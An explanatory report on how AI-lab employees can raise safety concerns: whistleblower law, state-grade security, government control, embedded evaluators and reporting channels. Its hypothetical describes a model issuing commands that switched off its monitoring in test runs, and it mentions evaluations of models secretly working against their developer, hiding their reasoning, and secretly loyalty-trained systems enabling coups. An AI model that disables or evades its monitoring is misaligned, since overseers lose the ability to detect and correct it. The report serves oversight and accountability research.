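The safety board probably did the most to get a reported danger taken seriously. Its staff could understand a dispute about mixing tanks, and they did not work for Bechtel, URS or DOE. It could also investigate a sensitive site and publish its findings, after giving DOE a chance to withhold restricted information. But the board could not give Tamosaitis his job back, so he needed a court for that, even though a court could not decide how to mix the waste.

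Damages may not give an employer a strong enough reason to avoid retaliation. Suppose a contractor will earn $6 million by meeting a deadline, and sees a one-in-five chance that removing an engineer who objects will cost it $4.1 million several years later. The expected cost is $820,000, less than a seventh of the fee. The deterrent was even weaker at Hanford, because Bechtel stood to lose the fee while URS faced the federal lawsuit. Hanford Challenge (2016), which campaigns for whistleblowers at the site, wanted Congress to add punitive damages and let workers go straight to a jury.

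Contractors may not even bear the whole cost, because DOE generally reimburses reasonable legal expenses. This lets a contractor prolong a case at public expense against a worker who may be paying for her own lawyer or doing without one. In a sample of 30 Part 708 cases, lawyers had written 26 of the contractors' responses, while 22 of the whistleblowers appeared to have no lawyer. The argument for reimbursement is that a contractor doing the government's work will face some unfounded complaints, and would otherwise add the cost of fighting them to its price.

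DOE generally can't reimburse the costs of a whistleblower case that the contractor has lost, but it can reimburse a settlement. A contractor with a weak defence therefore has a good reason to settle before a judge rules. The 2013 law allows DOE to reimburse a settlement only if the worker had "very little likelihood" of winning. Six of the ten contractors that GAO examined had not adopted the new terms, including all five at Hanford. The stricter rule also depends on DOE's lawyers judging each claim honestly, and DOE's inspector general found three settlements, together worth more than $1.8 million, that the department had reimbursed with no evidence of a proper review.

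## What would state-grade security or a government AI project do to dissent?

To keep out the world's best intelligence services, an AI developer would have to vet its staff much as a spy agency does, divide them into groups that can't share information with each other, and restrict their phones and travel. The government might also run some of the work itself, as it did with the first nuclear weapons. Guarding model weights this closely need not stop anyone from reporting a danger, but secrecy about research methods and test results easily could. In government work, reporting a danger to the wrong person can be a crime.

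### RAND's five security levels

The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes five levels of protection. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists.

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
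| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for level 5, appeared in a first version in 2026. Its chapter on *Security Architecture* sorts employees into five grades by their access to models and critical equipment, and sets how deeply each grade is vetted and monitored. The standard describes this as the closest a private company can get to government security clearances. Its rules for buildings draw on those for the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive secrets, and where phones are normally not allowed.

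Algorithmic secrets need even tighter control of people, because they can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a separate five-level scale for them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. At the third level, a company formally classifies its secrets and divides staff into compartments, or groups that can see only what their own work requires. The top two levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this might take years and need the government's help.

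Vetting could remove some critics before they saw anything sensitive. American clearance investigators examine people's foreign ties, debts and past rule-breaking, and normally only citizens can be cleared, which would exclude many AI researchers. If a company also screened for disgruntlement, it would probably reject dissenters along with some people who pose a real risk.

A phone ban would do less harm, because a whistleblower who couldn't photograph a screen could still describe what she saw to an official that evening. A rule that staff need permission to talk to outsiders would be more serious, because any unapproved call would break the rule, whatever was discussed. California's SB 53 exempts protected reports from such rules, but to claim the exemption, an employee might have to reveal that she had made a report.

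Compartmentalization may affect dissent the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting where complete secrets exist so that a thief gets only a fragment, but this also leaves honest employees with only a fragment. Ruth, the invented evaluator, found the report of 14 bad test runs because she could open another team's folder. In a strictly compartmented company, one team would know about the 14 runs and another would write the public document that listed none of them. Perhaps nobody below senior management would see both the report and the document.

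### What developers had done by late 2026

OpenAI had moved some way in this direction by July 2025, according to a Financial Times report that cited unnamed people close to the company. It had introduced "information tenting", which restricted access to sensitive algorithms and new products. *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched* (Gülen, 2025) gives the example of o1, a reasoning model that only designated staff could work with during its development. *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) reports that the rules also limited which employees could discuss projects in shared spaces, and that the company had installed fingerprint scanners and kept some technology on computers that were never connected to the internet.

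SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vetted staff more closely, and that it sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anyone who can use a product can collect its outputs, so restricting what employees know would do little to prevent distillation. Tenting makes more sense against spies and staff hired away by rivals, whom OpenAI also had reason to fear.

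Outsiders can't easily tell which of RAND's security levels a company has reached. The speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, said that companies don't publish their level, and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, though she expected this to become less common. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. In September 2026, somebody was able to hide a recorder in a conference room used by OpenAI's executives.

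Probably no developer has reached level 5, because the standard is new and some of the necessary hardware will take years to design. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who helped write both RAND reports, proposes a national program to get there, covering personnel, buildings, hardware and software.

### Protecting a model without hiding its faults

Weights are relatively easy to guard without silencing anyone, because they are large and few people need to read them. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require open access to the full weights, so a company can let staff use the model through an interface that resists copying. An evaluator can then run tests and record the results without being able to steal the model.

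The difference in size between a model and a document also helps. Suppose a company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold a two-terabyte model. A thief using the entire allowance would need about five and a half years to get the whole model out, while Ruth could send her test report in a moment. The limit does not depend on anyone's motives, and nobody has to read her messages to enforce it.

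Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect without restricting speech, but they are usually separate from evidence of danger. Knowing that a model switched off its monitoring in 14 of 200 runs would not help a rival build such a model. A company could therefore restrict the training method to a few people and share the finding much more widely.

Sometimes an employee can't describe a safety problem without revealing sensitive information. An unpublished training method may have caused the problem, or the test result may itself be hazardous. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of power station, publishing the result would show criminals what to try and foreign governments which model to steal. Those are good reasons to keep the result from the public, but not from a regulator with secure offices.

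Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which secrets deserve protection. That is reasonable for a security framework, since only the company knows how valuable its methods are. But a manager could also put an embarrassing test result in the most restricted category, and few people would be able to object.

### Three arrangements

The US government is not known to run its own frontier AI project, so the last row of this table is a projection from current law. The other two rows also assume stricter compartmentalization than most developers appear to use.

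| Arrangement | Who could learn of a danger | Whom they could lawfully tell | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company with hardened security | Staff in the same compartment, senior managers, perhaps directors and outside evaluators | Managers, directors, regulators, Congress, their own lawyer | Job, equity, a lawsuit over secrets |
| Company doing classified work | Cleared staff on the contract and the government customer | Cleared managers, inspectors general, members of Congress by approved routes | All of that, plus their clearance and possibly their liberty |
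| Government-run project | Cleared project staff, officials, any members of Congress who are told | Superiors, inspectors general, members of Congress by approved routes | Job, clearance, possibly their liberty and any chance of similar work elsewhere |

In the private company, hardened security changes what Ruth can find out and prove, but not whom she can legally tell. She could still write to California's attorney general, and her company could not make that a crime by marking the test report "secret".

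Some developers already do classified work. Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon became public in April 2026, and two Google DeepMind researchers resigned that autumn over the company's military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that one of them, Sofia Liguori, said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, but it did not change existing contracts. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure. Liguori could criticise the Pentagon deal because its existence was public, but somebody who worked on it could face prosecution for describing a classified test.

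An engineer on a Pentagon contract might have better protection than Ruth for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The whistleblower law for defence contractors covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if they fall short of the catastrophe that SB 53 requires. But the engineer could not send classified results to California's attorney general, and her lawyer might not have clearance to read them. If she gave them to a newspaper, she could face up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act. The defence contractor law also doesn't protect intelligence agencies' contractors when they disclose information about intelligence activities. They depend on the slower and weaker route through the intelligence inspectors general.

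She might avoid part of this problem by repeating the test on the company's ordinary commercial model. If the same fault appeared there, outside the contract, the result would probably be unclassified, though she would be wise to ask a cleared lawyer before assuming so.

Whistleblower protection in a government-run project would depend heavily on which agency ran it. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees of most departments, but the president may exclude a unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Pentagon can also limit reports on its most secret programs to a few senior members of Congress, who may have no staff able to evaluate an AI test. If the government had merged the leading developers into one project, a researcher who lost her clearance would have no rival developer to join.

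Dissent could cost employees money even if it revealed no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without CIA review, though his employment agreement required him to let the agency review it first. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it. A government AI project would probably require similar agreements. If Jacob Coxon had signed one, he might have had to wait for officials to approve his public warning about AI.

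### The rule against classifying wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection with national security. People with authorised access to a document who think it is wrongly classified may challenge the decision, and agencies must not punish them for it. If the agency rejects the challenge, they can appeal to an interagency panel.

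Private companies have no such general rule for their own confidentiality labels, so on this point an employee of a government project would be better off, at least formally.

However, the rule depends on the official's purpose. Suppose a government model resists shutdown during a cyberattack exercise, and officials classify the result because it shows which foreign networks the model can enter. The secrecy hides their failure to control the model, but it also has a legitimate purpose, so an employee would struggle to prove that the officials only wanted to avoid embarrassment. She must also treat the result as classified while she challenges its classification, and the order gives her no right to enforce its terms in court. Thomas Drake faced charges partly over a document whose classification was in doubt.

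The order limits how far the government can extend secrecy into private companies. Under it, officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so they could not simply classify a developer's test of its own model. Congress could change this, as it did for nuclear weapons designs, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment they are created.

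### For and against government control

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies were close to handing China the secrets of superhuman AI. He thought only state-grade security could prevent this, with researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring and less free to leave. He also expected the government to take over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not resist a determined state. He would rather trust an elected government's chain of command than a chief executive.

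He also made a safety argument for secrecy. A country that is well ahead can slow down to fix a dangerous model, but it may feel that it can't if a rival has stolen its methods. Critics of secrecy sometimes overlook this serious argument, but it depends on somebody inside noticing the danger and the people in charge hearing about it. Under the security he describes, his own brainstorming document might have been classified, and sending it out could have been a crime.

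Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry more about leaders. Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. Capable AI systems could replace many of those people. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems, or with systems secretly trained to be loyal to him, might need very little help. This could happen in a company or a government, but few people would be able to discover it in a small, secret project.

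The three authors still want strong protection against insiders who tamper with models, along with outside scrutiny and wider sharing of AI capabilities, so that no small group has sole control. Requiring two people to approve any change to a model would help against both a spy and a would-be dictator, while hiding the record of those changes from everyone except the leader's allies would help only the dictator.

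Supporters of a government project can reply that it would bring oversight from inspectors general, congressional committees and courts, while a private company may have only a board that its chief executive dominates. This argument has some merit. Inspectors general can demand documents from their agencies, and Congress can cut off a project's money. In the nuclear weapons complex, a federal board of outside experts got the government to take Walter Tamosaitis's engineering concerns seriously.

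But these overseers can lose their independence. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

Developments at the government's small AI testing centre are also discouraging. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials who described this did so anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. Being closer to the president would not help an employee whose test result embarrassed the White House, though it may, as some people think, bring the centre more influence and money.

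Government control would probably make it easier to report lawbreaking to an independent official and harder to warn the public about a danger that breaks no law. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the officials can act against the project's leaders. Several competing projects would be safer for dissenters than a single one, because an employee who resigned could work at another. However, they would also give foreign spies more places to steal from.

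### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

So far the Trump administration has left AI development to companies. On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

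None of the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions employees who report problems. The board committee is supposed to receive reports from the teams that run the controls, which could give some evaluators a regular route to directors. But a manager could edit a team's report, and the route might not cover evidence like Ruth's, which she found in another team's folder.

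The companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to have each board committee meet by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers reports from staff.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy, on 4 October. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until about 12 February 2027. The charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is building a system for companies to report such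 incidents. As described, the system would take reports from companies, so it would not help an employee whose managers had decided not to report an incident.

The task force could still add a way for employees to report concerns. Its remit includes threats to civil liberties, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He suggested using outside auditors. Employees could help those auditors decide what to examine.

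Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the Director of National Intelligence. Tulsi Gabbard held that post when a complaint about her took eight months to reach Congress. If the government put an AI project inside an intelligence agency, an employee's complaint about it might have to go through the same official who coordinates AI policy for the president.

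## Can employees take concerns to outside evaluators?

Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. An OpenAI employee can talk privately with some evaluators only if the company has approved her in advance. The law does not clearly protect employees of either company if their managers punish them for what they told an evaluator.

### Access by contract

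An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with the company's agreement. A regulator's powers come from the law, so a company can't turn inspectors away. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, but auditors check them against a fixed standard, and the law sometimes requires the audit. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A journalist owes the company no secrecy but normally can't see its systems. An embedded evaluator can see them because it has agreed to confidentiality and to limits on what it publishes.

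Those limits were tight until recently. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had evaluated under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of a pilot with several developers. A reader's comment on that report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the pilot silently at any time. According to the reader, METR also said it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and had left out unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards in future.

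### Anthropic and METR

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Reuters story that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors.

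Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, the risks of a model acting against its developer's intentions. The company excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures (the models' basic designs) from this sharing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share an architecture when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval. METR's team has signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

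Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. No neutral person appears to have the power to settle such a dispute. METR's only remedy is to complain publicly, though a complaint from an evaluator that Anthropic chose for its credibility would embarrass the company.

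Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. An employee with a concern about biological weapons might naturally take it to SecureBio, but METR would be better able to publish it.

METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. It is less clear whether Accenture, another of its evaluators, meets this standard. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new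 safeguards. Some critics compare such arrangements to the conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to do the evaluations instead.

### OpenAI's pilot and the November agreements

OpenAI let one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spend three weeks trying to defeat the system it uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* entry for 22 October. Hindustan Times reported that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which a company has good reason to keep secret until it fixes them.

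Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) handled this problem better in their earlier report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This let readers judge how much the missing material mattered without seeing it.

In September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-like access for outside evaluators. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November offer much less, as the terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and may set its own priorities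 within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader study. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four evaluators was asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Zvi considers an evaluator's main job. They also can't read OpenAI's Slack, where its staff talk to each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the Apollo terms comes from Apollo's announcement.

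OpenAI says that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is fair for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI promised employee-like access two months earlier.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak to the evaluators? | Employees in general, outside the excluded categories | Not public | Approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
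| Does management learn of the conversation? | Not public | Not public | Yes, if the employee is not on the approved list |
| What may the evaluators publish? | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Findings, less OpenAI's redactions | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Who settles a dispute over redactions? | Anthropic has the last word; METR may object publicly | Not public | Not public; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
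| Who can end the arrangement early? | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The last row could affect all the others. An evaluator who knows the company can end the arrangement at any time has a reason to avoid annoying it, as METR apparently did in its early pilot.

Employees would also benefit from knowing whether Anthropic can see what they tell METR. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but neither organisation appears to have said whether Anthropic agreed. METR's team uses Anthropic's computers, so an employee who wants privacy would be wise to talk in person.

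### How Ruth could use an evaluator

Suppose Ruth works at a company with Anthropic's terms and tells a METR researcher which folder holds the report of the 14 bad test runs. If the researcher's access covers that folder, he can open the report, compare it with the published safety document and ask the other team what went wrong. Ruth has copied nothing, and the secret has stayed inside the company. METR can base its findings on the report without mentioning her. The researcher may also conclude that the test really was faulty, which Ruth could not establish alone.

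A tip like hers could save an evaluator a lot of time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to read in six days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting.

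Ruth would also be less conspicuous at a company with Anthropic's terms. A conversation with METR would attract less attention if dozens of employees talked to the evaluators every week than if only a few people were allowed to.

Even if OpenAI had approved Ruth, Apollo could not publish what she said on her word alone. Apollo may use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

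There is a sensible reason for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and a careful reporter would also look for a second source. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim reveals that somebody made it. If the company has approved 12 people to speak to Apollo and only two of them know about the 14 runs, it will quickly work out who talked. Apollo could protect her by looking for the report before asking OpenAI anything, provided the report is among the material Apollo may see.

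### Permission and protection

An employer that invites staff to share information with an evaluator can't easily accuse them of leaking when they do. Such permission would have helped Tomek Korbak in his dispute with OpenAI over how he talked to METR. But permission to share doesn't prohibit retaliation, and American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid.

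California's SB 53 probably wouldn't help Ruth if she told only METR, because its list of recipients doesn't include outside safety groups. A METR researcher embedded at the company is still METR's employee, even though he may sit beside her and do much the same work as a colleague. The federal bill, S. 1792, would cover reports to people at the company who can deal with the problem, but a court would have to decide whether that includes an embedded evaluator. Congress or California could remove the doubt by adding evaluators to the list of recipients.

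Until then, Ruth would be safer if she also reported the 14 runs to her manager or to California's attorney general, since SB 53 covers reports to either. If she tells her manager, she gives up whatever privacy METR could offer. If she tells only the attorney general, she may keep that privacy for a while, but she might later have to show that the company knew about her report before it punished her.

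An evaluator can raise Ruth's concern with senior people who might not have listened to her, and it may be able to publish, but it can't reinstate her or stop a release.

### When the danger is in an excluded category

Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures could keep METR from hearing about a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, one of the dangers that worries safety researchers most. An Anthropic employee who feared that the company was considering such a design would need its approval before describing the design to METR.

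The companies have serious reasons for secrecy. A new architecture may be worth billions, and a METR researcher who learns about it at one developer may later work with a rival. Even if he kept every promise, he could find it hard to forget what he had learned. Evaluators also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Secrecy could also help safety, because other developers could learn from a leak how to build models that nobody can monitor.

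Critics reply that a company can't claim an evaluator understands its risks while withholding its most important design choices from that evaluator. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this was a key sticking point, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be needed to judge how dangerous a model is.

Evaluators can test a finished model without knowing its architecture. They can give it a task and check whether what it writes while working reveals what it is really doing. Apollo plans to assess whether it could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls, and a model that hid its reasoning should do badly on such a test, whatever its design. But Mikita Balesni wanted companies to rule out opaque designs before anyone built them. At that stage there is no model to test, so evaluators would have to rely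 mostly on the design.

An employee might avoid the problem by describing only the consequence, for example by telling METR that the next model will write down far less of its reasoning. This reveals no method, but like Balesni's proposal, it may hint at one. Anthropic has not said publicly which disclosures of this kind it would allow.

Anthropic's promise to share architectures case by case would be more useful if METR could ask for one without naming the employee who prompted the request. The company could also let one or two evaluators see every design if they agreed not to work with any other developer for a year or so. They would lose the chance to compare companies, which is much of what makes an experienced evaluator useful, but they could judge a dangerous design while the company could still abandon it.

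### The request for written rules

In their October letter, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied the next day that many of its researchers "already work with 3p [third-party] safety organizations productively", as quoted by ETV Bharat. OpenAI did not say what rules those researchers follow.

OpenAI has met the request only in part. The November terms specify whom Apollo may speak to and what it must do when anyone else approaches it, so employees can infer some of what they themselves may do. But the terms are written for evaluators and apply only to the contracted projects. They do not cover whether a researcher may discuss a policy proposal with somebody at Redwood, as Balesni did, or use Signal to reach METR when the investigation is urgent. OpenAI may have given its staff fuller rules privately,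 but it does not appear to have published any.

Anthropic's instructions are clearer because they give a general permission and then list the exceptions. But they cover only conversations with METR's team, so an employee who wants to talk to another evaluator has to look for another rule.

Written rules would also protect the company. OpenAI could reasonably require staff to use a messaging system that keeps records, and to get written approval that names the outsider and the subjects staff may discuss with them. Such a document would let either Balesni or OpenAI show what he was allowed to say to Greenblatt.

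## How can a company receive safety reports without letting secrets out?

A company can ask employees to report what is wrong and where the evidence is, without asking them to send the evidence. The company then preserves the evidence in place, and an independent person cleared to see its secrets reads it there.

Whistleblowers often take documents because they think nobody will believe them otherwise or, like Charles Erhart, because they fear someone will destroy the evidence. If employees could count on the company to preserve the evidence within a day, they would have much less need to copy it. A security team could then be more confident that someone copying thousands of files was not trying to report a danger.

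None of this protects an employee from a company determined to hide something, because the company owns the computers. Employees must therefore stay free to go to a regulator first.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose the board of Ruth's company has appointed an independent reviewer, Omar (also invented), who may open any file in the company. Only the board can dismiss him. An embedded evaluator could do the same job if the evaluator's contract gave enough access.

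Ruth fills in the reporting form on her own phone because her work laptop would log the visit. She names the folder and the report, and writes that the published safety document leaves out the 14 runs in which a model switched off its monitoring. She attaches no files and doesn't describe how the company trained the model. An outside firm hosts the form and gives her a password to an inbox, so Omar can ask her questions without learning her name.

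On Tuesday morning Omar orders staff to preserve the evidence, as companies routinely do when they expect a lawsuit. His order covers every test report on that model from the past six months, along with the transcripts, edit histories and messages about them, so the IT staff can't tell which report matters. Their software also computes a fingerprint of each file, a string of 64 characters that changes if a single letter does. Omar deposits the fingerprints with an outside law firm. They reveal almost nothing about a long document, but they can be used later to check whether anyone has changed it.

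Omar spends the next week reading the files in the company's office. He asks the testing team about five reports it marked invalid, including Ruth's, so that his questions don't single hers out. The team says a bug sometimes crashed the monitoring software. Omar finds that this happened in 3 of the 14 runs, but in the other 11, the transcripts show the model issuing the command that stopped the monitor. Whoever marked Ruth's report invalid may have honestly generalised from the first few runs.

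Omar writes a one-page finding that contains no secrets. He describes the training method in a separate annex, which stays in the restricted folder. He sends both to a vice president who is cleared for the project and had no part in the published document. She has seven days to accept or reject the finding in writing. She rejects it because the tested version of the model never went on sale.

Omar passes her reason on to Ruth through the inbox. Ruth recognises the version number and replies that the company released that version in May under another name. Omar confirms this from the release records within an hour. Without Ruth's reply, he might have closed the case on a false explanation, so a company loses a useful check if it only thanks people for their reports.

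The vice president now argues that the test was unrealistic and still refuses to correct the document. Omar takes the dispute to a board committee, which reaches no decision within 30 days. He then confidentially sends California's attorney general his finding and the location of the annex. The state's lawyers can demand the right files by name and read the annex in the company's office. Omar's contract has to explicitly allow his disclosure, or the company might sue him for it.

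If the crashes had explained all 14 runs, Omar would have closed the case in the second week, and nobody would have lost a secret or come under suspicion.

### Why a size limit protects weights but not ideas

The data limits that protect model weights elsewhere in a company also work for a reporting channel. Suppose Ruth's company lets reporters attach a file of up to 5 megabytes, enough for a long document with charts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, which is 200,000 times as much. A thief sending one full attachment a day would need about 548 years to steal the model. A hundred thieves would still need about five and a half years, and somebody would notice 100 full-size attachments arriving every day.

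A thief could send fewer files by compressing the model, but at half a byte per parameter they would still need 100,000 files, which is far too many to be feasible. However, if a company made its model by lightly adjusting one that anyone can download, the adjustments alone might fit into a few attachments. The most advanced developers mostly train their models from scratch, so this seldom matters to them.

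A size limit doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, since a 5-megabyte file can hold more than 30,000 sentences of 150 characters. A limit low enough to block one sentence would also stop Ruth from naming the folder. Software could search reports for forbidden terms, but an engineer can describe a method in ordinary words, and she may need some of those terms to explain the danger.

The company therefore has to control who reads a report that contains a design secret. The form could include a question about whether the problem can be understood without restricted information. If the reporter answers no, she leaves the technical field empty, and Omar arranges to read or discuss the details in a secure room. He should tell as few people as possible. If each recipient has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the risk that at least one of them does is about 3% with three recipients and about 40%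 with 50.

The real percentage is unknown, and it is probably lower for a regulator's trained inspector than for someone who changes jobs every year. But the comparison shows why a company may reasonably object to copying every report to a large committee. That objection does not apply to sending reports to one cleared person from outside its management.

### Rules for leak investigations

A safe reporting channel is of little use if the company's investigators can find out who used it, so before its next leak, Ruth's company would need rules to prevent that.

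An independent lawyer should review the evidence before investigators identify anyone. When prosecutors seize a lawyer's computer, they often have separate staff remove confidential messages to clients before investigators read the rest. In 2019 a federal appeals court objected to letting the government's own staff do this, so a company has good reason to use an outsider. The outside lawyer would search employees' messages for contacts with the newspaper that published the leak, and withhold anything sent to a regulator, a lawyer or the reporting channel. Investigators could then learn that an employee had no contact with the newspaper without learning that she had written to the attorney general. The outside lawyer should screen personal phones in the same way, if the company is allowed to examine them at all.

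Leak investigators should also have no access to the channel's records. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) only partly separates receiving reports from investigating leaks. Staff can report misconduct to the Global Security Investigations team, but security staff may also investigate misconduct, including leaks to the media. Some reports, such as one about a stolen laptop, should go to security. But an employee who reports a manager there gives her name to people who may later have to look for a leaker. She can avoid this by using OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages.

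Anyone accused of a leak should get the allegation in writing, including the rule they allegedly broke, what they allegedly disclosed, to whom, and roughly when. Tomek Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had given its reason for firing him only orally, with "no details on what I said or did or when", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI called its investigation "thorough" in a statement printed in full in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even a thorough investigation can reach a wrong conclusion if the accused has no chance to explain a message.

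A written allegation could warn a thief or reveal the secret again. To address the first risk, the company can preserve the evidence and suspend the accused employee's access before giving her the allegation. To address the second, it can let her read the sensitive part in a secure room with a lawyer who has agreed to keep it confidential.

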